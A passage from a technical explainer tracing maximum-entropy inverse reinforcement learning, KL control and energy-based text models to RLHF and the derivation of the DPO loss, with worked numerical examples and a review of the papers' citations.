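| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | not available |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on every measure, but it matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the best alternative. More usefully in practice, it gave probabilities that Ziebart and colleagues could use with Bayes' rule to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which maximum-margin planning does not allow.

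The action-based model also uses exponentials, but it normalises them separately at each junction, which distorts the probabilities of whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits the probability equally at the first junction and again where the shared road divides, so those two routes get 25 per cent each and the other gets 50 per cent. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of one third.

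### When the outcome depends on luck

On a road map, a left turn always leads to the same road. For tasks that also involve chance, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied exp(r(τ)) by the probabilities of the chance events in the trajectory. They presented this as an approximation for cases in which randomness has little effect on behaviour.

It can fail badly in other cases. Suppose a safe action pays 1, while a gamble pays 2 or −1 with equal chance. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. The trajectory form gives these weights:

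| Trajectory | Chance | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 | 0.412 |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 7.389 | 3.695 | 0.560 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.028 |

The probability of gambling is 0.560 + 0.028, or about 0.59. The model also implies that 95 per cent of gambles win, although the coin is fair, because the formula treats the outcome as if the agent could choose it in exchange for a penalty. A win has a reward of 2, and the penalty for its probability of one half is log 2 = 0.69. This leaves 1.31, which is more than the reward for the safe action.

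*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by maximising causal entropy, which is the entropy of the agent's actions when each action depends only on what the agent knows at the time. The entropy of the whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

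The difference appears in the value of an action a taken in a situation s, written Q(s,a). Let V be the soft value and P(s′|s,a) the chance that the action leads to situation s′. Then

trajectory form: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)),

causal form: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

In both forms, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the actions, and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The causal form takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes and uses the exponential only for choices, so the gamble's value is 0.5 instead of 1.355. The probability of choosing it is 1.649/(1.649 + 2.718), or about 0.38.

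Multiplying all the payoffs by five describes an agent that makes fewer mistakes, so the probability of gambling, the inferior option, should fall. It falls to 0.08 in the causal form but rises to 0.99 in the trajectory form. No rescaling of the payoffs brings the trajectory form's probability below 0.486, so that model could not fit an expert who gambled 38 per cent of the time.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two forms using a chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid, where attempts to move often failed at random. The causal form predicted the agents' actions better throughout.

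If every action has only one possible result, the average over s′ has a single term and the two formulas are the same, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. Writing text meets this condition because adding a given token to a passage always produces the same longer passage, so the simpler trajectory form is exact for a language model that writes an answer on its own. Chance matters again when the model waits for a user's reply or a search result partway through.

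### Solving the inner problem

Each reward update requires the model's average features, which depend on the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Every training step therefore means solving a complete planning problem. The backward calculation works for a road map, but it needs a manageable list of situations and known transition probabilities.

In the mid-2000s, Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov studied a class of control problems in which this planning step is unusually easy. The system has passive dynamics, p(s′|s), which describe how it moves without any control. The controller can choose different probabilities for the next situation, but pays the KL divergence from the passive ones. With the notation z(s) = exp(V(s)), the optimal solution satisfies

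z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′),

and the best controlled probabilities are proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′). The equation is linear in z, so standard linear algebra can solve it, and simulated runs of the uncontrolled system can estimate z. This approach is known as KL control. If the passive dynamics are a reference model and the controller picks the next token, the objective is the one used in alignment, with β = 1.

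KL control also explains when the trajectory form is correct. Suppose an agent could bias the coin in the gamble, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a fair coin. It would do best to win 95 per cent of the time, and the gamble would be worth 1.355 after subtracting the penalty. The trajectory form gives these same numbers, so it is correct for an agent that controls the odds, as a language model does when it chooses its next token, but not for an agent facing a fair coin.

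Soft Q-learning, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not need known transition probabilities. A neural network learns Q, the long-run value of each action, from experience, much as in standard Q-learning. Soft Q-learning sets the value of a situation to the log-sum-exp of Q over actions, whereas standard Q-learning uses the value of the best action. This yields a random policy of the causal form, but running the algorithm to completion after every change in the reward would still take far too much computation.

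Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, avoids solving the planning problem completely. It draws trajectories from a second distribution, the sampler q, and corrects for the mismatch with importance weights:

Z = average of exp(r(τ)) / q(τ) over trajectories drawn from q.

If three trajectories have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then Z = 1 + 2.718 + 7.389 = 11.107. When q is uniform, the three possible weights are 3, 8.15 and 22.17, which average 11.107 but vary a lot from sample to sample. If q never produces the third trajectory, the estimate approaches 3.718 as we draw more samples. If q is proportional to exp(r(τ)), every weight equals 11.107, so one sample gives Z exactly.

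The best sampler is therefore the model itself, and guided cost learning moves q towards it. After each change in the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning raise the sampler's average reward plus its entropy. This sum is the alignment objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference model. The sampler doesn't have to be optimal, since the weights correct for the remaining difference, but it has to cover the important trajectories. Finn, Levine and Abbeel mixed the expert's demonstrations into the samples to help cover them. The procedure produces both a reward and a policy that imitates the expert.

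### One procedure under three names

Image researchers had meanwhile been training pairs of networks in a similar way. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator classifies generated samples as real.

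Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied this to behaviour in 2016, in generative adversarial imitation learning. The policy is the generator, the expert's demonstrations are the data, and the discriminator's output serves as the reward. According to *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Ho and Ermon derived the method from IRL by adding a particular penalty on the reward function, and deliberately skipped recovering the reward. The user keeps the policy the method produces and discards the discriminator.

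Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a small change to the discriminator makes the correspondence exact. The best possible discriminator gives a trajectory the probability p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)) of being real, where p is the data distribution and q the generator's. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this entire ratio. But if we can compute q(τ), we can insert it and learn only p(τ). Using the exponential model for p(τ) gives

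D(τ) = [ exp(r(τ))/Z ] / [ exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ) ] = σ( r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ) ),

with Z as a trainable number. This is the classifier that Gutmann and Hyvärinen used in noise contrastive estimation, with one noise sample per data point, except that the noise now comes from a generator that is itself in training.

Finn and colleagues then worked through the three quantities that training adjusts. For the partition function, let m(τ) be the average of exp(r(τ))/Z and q(τ), which estimates the density of an equal mixture of real and generated trajectories. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives

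Z = average of exp(r(τ)) / m(τ) over the mixture.

This is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with the demonstrations mixed in.

The derivative of the same loss with respect to the reward's parameters is a weighted average of the reward's gradient over the mixture, with weights exp(r(τ))/(Z m(τ)), minus the average of that gradient over the demonstrations. The weighted average estimates the average over samples from the model, so each step follows the maximum-likelihood gradient of MaxEnt IRL.

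For the generator, they used a loss that averages log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ) over its samples. Substituting D leaves

average of log q(τ) − r(τ) + log Z,

which is the KL divergence from the generator to the exponential model. Reducing it raises reward and entropy together, as the sampler's training does in guided cost learning. Nothing in the argument requires τ to be behaviour, so replacing r with −E gives a way to train any energy-based model.

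The equivalence holds only if Z is at its best value for the current reward and the importance weights stay fixed while we differentiate. We must also be able to compute the generator's probabilities, which rules out most image GANs of the time. Language models do allow this, and Finn and colleagues suggested language as an application.

When a generator's probabilities are available, though, we can also train it on the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, without an adversary. Finn and colleagues argued for the adversarial loss because it uses the direction of the KL divergence that favours the main peaks, so a generator too simple to represent the data produces less varied samples rather than less realistic ones. Direct imitation also suffers from compounding errors, as small mistakes lead the policy into situations that the expert never encountered. They based this argument on earlier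 experience in robotics and reported no new experiments.

### Learning to score reasoning steps

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to language models that solve math and coding problems. Checking only the final answer gives one reward for a long chain of reasoning. A process reward model scores each step, but training one usually requires labelled steps or many extra attempts from each partial solution. Wu and colleagues instead tried to learn the scores from complete expert solutions. They used 7,000 problems in each field, with four solutions to each from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

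The method alternates between training a reward model, which scores every token, and training a policy, which writes solutions. Each reward update raises the scores of expert solutions and lowers the scores of the policy's solutions, using importance weights of exp(r(τ))/π(τ) for the policy's solutions, as in guided cost learning. The policy then trains on the new scores with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt.

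Wu and colleagues tested two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five math and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | 3B, math | 3B, coding | 4B, math | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Direct imitation of the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RLOO with answer checking only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
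| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Direct imitation made both models worse, which fits the argument of Finn and colleagues. rePIRL scored 1.8 to 4.3 points higher than RLOO alone. The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 2.8, but its table supports 1.8. Most of that 1.8-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, on which the 3B model's score rose from 3.3 to 10.0 per cent, or from one problem to three. On the 4B model, rePIRL beat RLOO on four of the five math benchmarks. Training the 3B model on math took 13.3 hours with rePIRL, compared with 9 for RLOO alone.

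These runs still relied mainly on answer checking, since the learned reward had a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Wu and colleagues also changed the classical method to keep training stable. They averaged the token scores instead of adding them, used only the policy's failed solutions as negatives, and counted its corrected solutions as expert ones. The reward model therefore learned from the answer checker as well as from the expert, and its updates no longer followed the exact likelihood gradient of MaxEnt IRL.

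In a further experiment, they froze the 4B reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of the policy on another set of math problems, without checking the answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with checked answers.

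## How did these ideas reach language models?

Between 2017 and 2022, two groups of researchers reached the same exponential form from different starting points. One group, at OpenAI and DeepMind, learned rewards from people's comparisons. The OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models, adding a penalty from control theory. The other group, at Naver Labs Europe, an industrial laboratory in France, first defined an energy-based model of text and then looked for a way to train a language model to approximate it.

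### Rewards from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations, but people can't demonstrate everything they want a machine to do. For example, nobody can show a robot with a nonhuman body how to move its joints, though most people can judge which of two attempts looks better. Learning a reward from these judgements requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on the reward.

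In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for ranking items that judges compare two at a time. Each item i has a positive strength v_i, and

P(i preferred to j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j).

Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess players in 1929. If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward, v_i = exp(r_i), the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), the logistic function of the difference in reward. Alignment researchers use the Bradley–Terry model in this form.

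The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the formula to larger sets of options in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on offer. Take one option as a standard, and let v_i be the ratio of option i's probability to the standard's. Within any set, the probabilities are then proportional to the v_i, and since they add up to one,

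P(i) = v_i / Σ v_j.

With v_i = exp(r_i), this is a Boltzmann distribution whose partition function covers only the options offered. Suppose a person chooses among responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The model gives C a probability of 0.665, B 0.245 and A 0.090. If we remove A, C's probability rises to 0.731, but C is still 2.718 times as likely as B. The partition function has only two or three terms, so fitting rewards to choices avoids the difficulty of summing over all possible texts.

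*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley–Terry model to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Others had learned rewards from comparisons before, but on much smaller problems. Three processes ran at once: the policy acted and trained on a neural network's current rewards, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and the network adjusted its rewards to make those choices probable under the Bradley–Terry model. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

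Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. The predicted probability is then 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r_i − r_j), which never exceeds 0.95. They also used no KL penalty. Their policies started from random weights, so there was no earlier behaviour worth preserving.

### The penalty

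Researchers who wanted to improve a model that had already learned from data did have something to preserve. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a recurrent network to write melodies and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the original network and maximised

(average reward)/c − KL(policy ‖ original network),

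where c plays the role of β. They took this objective from Kappen and Todorov's KL control, with the original network as the uncontrolled behaviour. One of their reasons was that "the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted". Another was that the penalty keeps the samples varied.

The second reason becomes clearer if we split the penalty in two:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of log π_ref over the policy's samples) + (entropy of π).

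The first term rewards outputs to which the original model assigns high probability, and the second rewards variety. Jaques and colleagues also tested a version without the entropy term, and its optimal policy always gives the same output. In the three-response example with β = 1, the sum of r and log π_ref is −0.693 for A, −0.204 for B and 0.391 for C, so the best policy without the entropy term always answers C.

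Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the same objective to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained the chatbots on a fixed set of recorded chats and inferred rewards from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. A policy that cannot try out responses during training tends to overestimate the value of those that are rare in its data. The first term of the penalty therefore steered the policy towards responses that were "realistic, and likely to be in the batch". The entropy term encouraged variety, because dialogue models often "collapse to an uninteresting, small number of repeated samples".

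Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the learned reward and the penalty together. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, and asked people to pick the best of four outputs. Their reward model maximised the probability of those picks under Luce's formula. They credited the penalty to both papers by Jaques and colleagues and listed three purposes for it:

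- "it plays the role of an entropy bonus";
- it keeps the policy near "the range where r is valid";
- in the style tasks it serves to "encourage coherence and topicality", because the people judging the outputs rated only style.

After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to GPT-2's 88 per cent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 per cent for vivid description. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that hurried labellers were treating copied text as a sign of accuracy.

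In OpenAI's first paper on the subject, Ziegler and colleagues also gave the target distribution as the optimal policy, without citing a source. They used it only to check how well reinforcement learning had worked. For a test reward they could compute exactly, they drew many continuations from the starting model, reweighted them by exp(r/β) and estimated the reward the optimal policy would earn. After two million training continuations, the trained policy still earned well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

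In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to comparing two outputs at a time and worked more closely with their labellers. The penalty now measured the policy's distance from a model already trained on human-written summaries. They wrote that it deters the policy "from collapsing to a single mode" and from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

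In 2016, the reason for the penalty was that the original network contained information missing from the reward. By 2020, the stated concern was that the reward model's scores are reliable only on text like its training data. None of the four papers justified the penalty by the distribution it leads to.

### Starting from the target

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman at Naver used the form of Rosenfeld's sentence models in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019), multiplying a neural language model's probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. They fitted the weights to data by maximum likelihood, then trained a second autoregressive model to imitate the fitted model. This training required samples from the fitted model, which they could draw only in simple cases.

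They removed this requirement in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) with a method called the distributional policy gradient. Let w(y) be the unnormalised weight of a sequence and p(y) = w(y)/Z the target. To bring a policy π towards p, we can maximise the average of log π(y) over samples from p, which is the same as minimising KL(p ‖ π). For a weight θ of the policy network, the gradient is

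Σ p(y) ∂log π(y)/∂θ = (1/Z) × average of [ w(y)/q(y) ] ∂log π(y)/∂θ, over y drawn from q,

where q is any distribution that we can sample from and that covers the target. The factor 1/Z is the same for every sample, so it only rescales the size of the training steps, and nobody has to compute it.

If q is the policy itself, the formula has the same form as the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning, which averages R(y) ∂log π(y)/∂θ for a reward R. Replacing the reward with w(y)/π(y) changes where training ends. In the three-response example, the weights are 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. A policy trained with these weights as rewards ends up always answering C. In the distributional version, the ratios w(y)/π(y) start at 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so C's probability rises fastest, which lowers its ratio. At the target, all three ratios equal Z = 2.793, so no response has an advantage over the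 others and training stops.

Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting this version to converge. They had more success when they drew samples from a separate copy of the policy and replaced the copy only when the current policy had improved. They tested the method on artificial strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the final model produced the pattern about 281 times as often as an ordinary model trained on the same strings, but with 20,000 strings the advantage disappeared. They had included the presence of the pattern among the features, so the experiment mainly tests whether a policy can reach a given target.

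### Controlling a whole distribution

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used the method to control GPT-2. Some requirements applied to every output, such as mentioning a particular topic, and others applied to the outputs as a whole, such as having half of all biographies describe women. By the maximum entropy principle, the distribution that meets the requirements while staying closest to the starting model is that model multiplied by exp(Σ λ_i f_i(y)), where f_i are the features and λ_i their weights.

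They found the weights by sampling texts from the starting model, reweighting them by the exponential and adjusting each λ_i until the reweighted averages were close to the required ones. With a single yes-or-no feature, we can calculate the weight by hand. Their starting model was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4 per cent of the biographies it generated were about women. To raise this to 50 per cent, we multiply the probability of each biography of a woman by 0.926/0.074 = 12.5 before normalising, so λ = log 12.5 = 2.53.

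The table shows the results of two runs, one for gender alone and one for four professions at once.

| Share of biographies | Before | Goal | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 35.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.3% |
| Art | 10.0% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The paper's results table gives slightly different figures for some of these, including 36.7 per cent for women. Khalifa and colleagues describe the professions as close to their goals, although for science the model reached only half the required share. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of approximating an energy-based model with an autoregressive one. But part of the gap may come from the target, because they stopped adjusting the weights once the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single requirement, that allows the target to miss its goal by up to ten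 percentage points.

They also compared their method with that of Ziegler and colleagues on 17 requirements that applied to every output. The older method satisfied the requirements slightly more often, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. When the goal was very positive text, two sentences made up nearly 8,000 of its 10,000 samples. This happened because the reinforcement-learning algorithm failed to reach the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Under the optimal policy, texts that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the original model.

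### Reward maximisation, distribution matching and Bayes

The gender example also suggests that the two approaches are more similar than they look. If the reward is 1 for every biography of a woman and 0 for all others, and β = 1/2.53 = 0.40, then the KL-penalised objective has exactly the same target as the 50 per cent requirement. Distributional control adds a way to find the right β.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, made the relationship explicit. They contrasted reward maximisation, which raises a score, with distribution matching, which first states a target and then approximates it. They showed that KL-penalised reinforcement learning also belongs to the second kind. We can see this by moving the penalty into the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did in practice:

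r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = β log( w(y)/π(y) ), where w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Both methods therefore compare the target's weight with the policy's probability. The distributional policy gradient uses the ratio w/π, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning uses its logarithm, which corresponds to minimising KL(π ‖ p) instead of KL(p ‖ π). At β = 1, a response with a reward of 20 has a starting ratio of about 485 million in the first method but counts as 20 in the second. This makes the first method's gradient very noisy when such responses are rare. To reduce the noise, Korbak and colleagues borrowed a standard technique from reinforcement learning and subtracted a baseline from the quantity that multiplies the gradient. The natural baseline for w/π is its average over the policy's samples, which is Z.

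In a second paper that year, Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the same objective as Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalises. If the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood, the target distribution is the posterior. Dividing the earlier expression for the objective by β gives

J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_target).

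Statisticians call this quantity the evidence lower bound and maximise it in variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute.

The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target from the choice of training algorithm. It also gives the penalty a purpose beyond preventing damage, which is to supply the prior that a posterior needs. The reading is literal when a text either meets a requirement or does not. In that case, the target that Khalifa and colleagues used is the starting model conditioned on meeting the requirement, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. The reading is less literal with a learned reward, because nobody has observed an event whose probability is exp(r/β), and developers set the strength of the "evidence" themselves when they choose β.

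### What the citations record

The authorship and reference lists document each line of work well. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarisation paper had also worked on the 2019 one, and three of those who wrote the 2019 paper had worked on the 2017 one. In the other line of work, Marc Dymetman co-wrote both 2019 papers, the 2020 paper and the 2022 comparison. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak writes that he had the initial idea for the Bayesian paper and sketched its central proof. He credits the direction of the comparison to all its authors jointly.

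The table lists whom each paper credited, and which related work is missing from its references.

| Paper | Sources for the reward or target | Sources for the KL penalty | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Bradley–Terry, Luce and Shepard, Elo chess ratings | no penalty | MaxEnt IRL, energy-based models, NCE |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Christiano and colleagues | both papers by Jaques and colleagues | Bradley–Terry, Luce, MaxEnt IRL, energy-based models, NCE |
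| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues, research on ranking search results | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Bradley–Terry, Luce |
| Parshakova and colleagues, 2019 | LeCun and colleagues, their own earlier paper | no penalty | Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 2020 | the maximum entropy principle, Hinton, LeCun and colleagues | Jaques and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues, as alternatives | Christiano and colleagues, MaxEnt IRL, NCE |

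The path from KL control to language models is documented, since OpenAI's researchers credited Jaques and colleagues, who credited Todorov and Kappen. Distributional control descends just as clearly from energy-based modelling. The two lines also share a source, because Parshakova and colleagues cited an early version of *Sequence Tutor*, though as an example of the optimisation approach they were moving away from.

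Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is less directly related. Jaques and colleagues noted in 2016 that it amounts to KL control with a flat prior, but they derived nothing from the connection. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited guided cost learning as an example of scaling up reward learning, but did not use its method. A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. The 2017 paper does not cite the 2016 paper that linked adversarial networks, inverse reinforcement learning and energy-based models, which Paul Christiano had co-written. The four-way loss of Ziegler and colleagues has the same softmax shape as the ranking form of noise contrastive estimation, but nothing in their references indicates that they took it from there.

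Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning from human feedback inherited assumptions along with its methods. Economics contributed the idea that a single number can represent what people want, though von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem supports this only for preferences that meet certain conditions. Psychologists studying animal learning contributed the notion of reward as a signal that shapes behaviour. Control theory supplied algorithms for problems with a clear measure of success, such as minimising the energy a machine uses. Lambert and colleagues point out that preferences change over time and differ between people, while reward models treat them as one fixed function. They call this kind of inheritance "vestigial" and observe that papers on human feedback rarely mention inverse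 reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the engineering path the field took.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a difference between economics and engineering that helps explain how this could happen. Economists mostly try to establish what people's preferences are and whether the data can identify them, while engineers usually take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it. Reward modelling uses the kind of model economists use but judges it the way engineers would. According to Lambert and colleagues, developers consider a reward model good if it is good for the downstream task.

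The record supports part of their argument. The formula for choices stayed in use from 2017 to 2020, but the references to Bradley, Terry and Luce disappeared. Neither OpenAI paper on language models includes or discusses the earlier 10 per cent allowance for random answers. But both papers examined other assumptions. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on choices, and reported that two of them picked the same best output out of four only about 60 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues showed that people's opinion of the summaries eventually falls as the policy is trained further towards a higher score, which contradicts the assumption that more reward means better behaviour. They also warned that researchers' own judgement is a poor standard for tasks on which people disagree.

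The older history is harder to establish from citations. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ziegler and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, so the link to utility theory rests on shared ideas. Lambert and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing continuous technical development from conceptual influence in their timeline.

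## How does DPO turn the energy-based optimum into a classification loss?

Reinforcement learning and the distributional policy gradient both move a policy towards the target distribution by generating text, scoring it and adjusting the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the generating and scoring. Rafailov and colleagues, who presented DPO at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, rearranged the formula for the best policy under a given reward to express the reward in terms of that policy. Developers can then train on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

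### From the target to the loss

Take the logarithm of both sides of the formula for the target distribution:

log π_target(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z = 1.027.

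The formula still contains Z(x), which nobody can compute for real text. But under the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences in reward. Call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l. The chance that a person prefers y_w is σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), and substituting the formula for each reward turns the difference into

β log( π_target(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π_target(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β log Z(x).

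Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two Z(x) terms cancel. For C against A, the remaining terms give 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, so the modelled probability of preferring C is σ(2) = 0.881, the same as under the original rewards.

We don't know the target, because we don't know the reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the trainable policy π in its place. This is legitimate because every policy is the target distribution for some reward, namely its own implicit reward, so adjusting the policy also adjusts a reward. Write u for the gap between the two implicit rewards:

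u = β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(u), and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression, with u as the log-odds that the labelled winner is the preferred response. Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train on the same loss, but their scores come from a separate network. In DPO the scores come from the language model itself, which is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

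Computing u takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) implements the loss in a few lines of code. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its two log-probabilities once, before training, which roughly halves peak memory.

### What a training step does

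Let θ be one of the policy's weights. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the reference model's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

gradient of the loss = −β σ(−u) [ ∂log π(y_w|x)/∂θ − ∂log π(y_l|x)/∂θ ].

Descending this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) scales the update and equals the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, currently gives to the wrong ranking of the two responses.

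| Gap u | Modelled chance of the labelled order | Loss | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins at u = 0 with a weight of one half. During training, the weight rises for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and falls for pairs that it ranks correctly with confidence.

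Even at the target, a label that prefers C to A still has a weight of 0.119, but labels that prefer A to C balance it. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, 88.1 per cent of them prefer C to A and 11.9 per cent prefer A to C. Each label from the smaller group pushes the other way with a weight of 0.881. The total push is therefore 0.881 × 0.119 in each direction, and training stops because the two cancel.

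Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important in practice when they compared DPO with an unlikelihood loss, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the factor σ(−u). The model trained with the unlikelihood loss produced meaningless text on summarisation and dialogue. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, this loss can keep falling as long as training makes the rejected responses less likely. In DPO, the factor σ(−u) shrinks the gradient as the gap u widens.

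The parameter β now determines how far the policy must move to produce a given preference probability. For an 88.1 per cent probability that C is preferred to A, the difference between the two log-ratios must be 2 at β = 1 but 20 at β = 0.1.

### Why log-ratios are enough

An ordinary reward model can produce any scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward is always β times a log-ratio of two distributions. Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewards of this form can still represent all the preferences and optimal policies that an unrestricted reward model can.

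*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two rewards equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, so that r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, because f(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also have the same optimal policy, because normalisation removes anything added equally to every response's reward. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12.

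The theorem states that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability and β is positive, every such class contains a reward of the form

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

for some policy π. The proof is short. Take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The new reward r′ satisfies

Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r′(x,y)/β) = 1,

so the terms of this sum are the probabilities of a policy, and r′ is its implicit reward. Each class has only one such member, because adding any non-zero f(x) would change the sum. In the example the member is −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The theorem also covers rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's choice formula to pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

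The result concerns functions, and says nothing about whether a particular network can represent the policy that the theorem supplies.

### What the equivalence with RLHF requires

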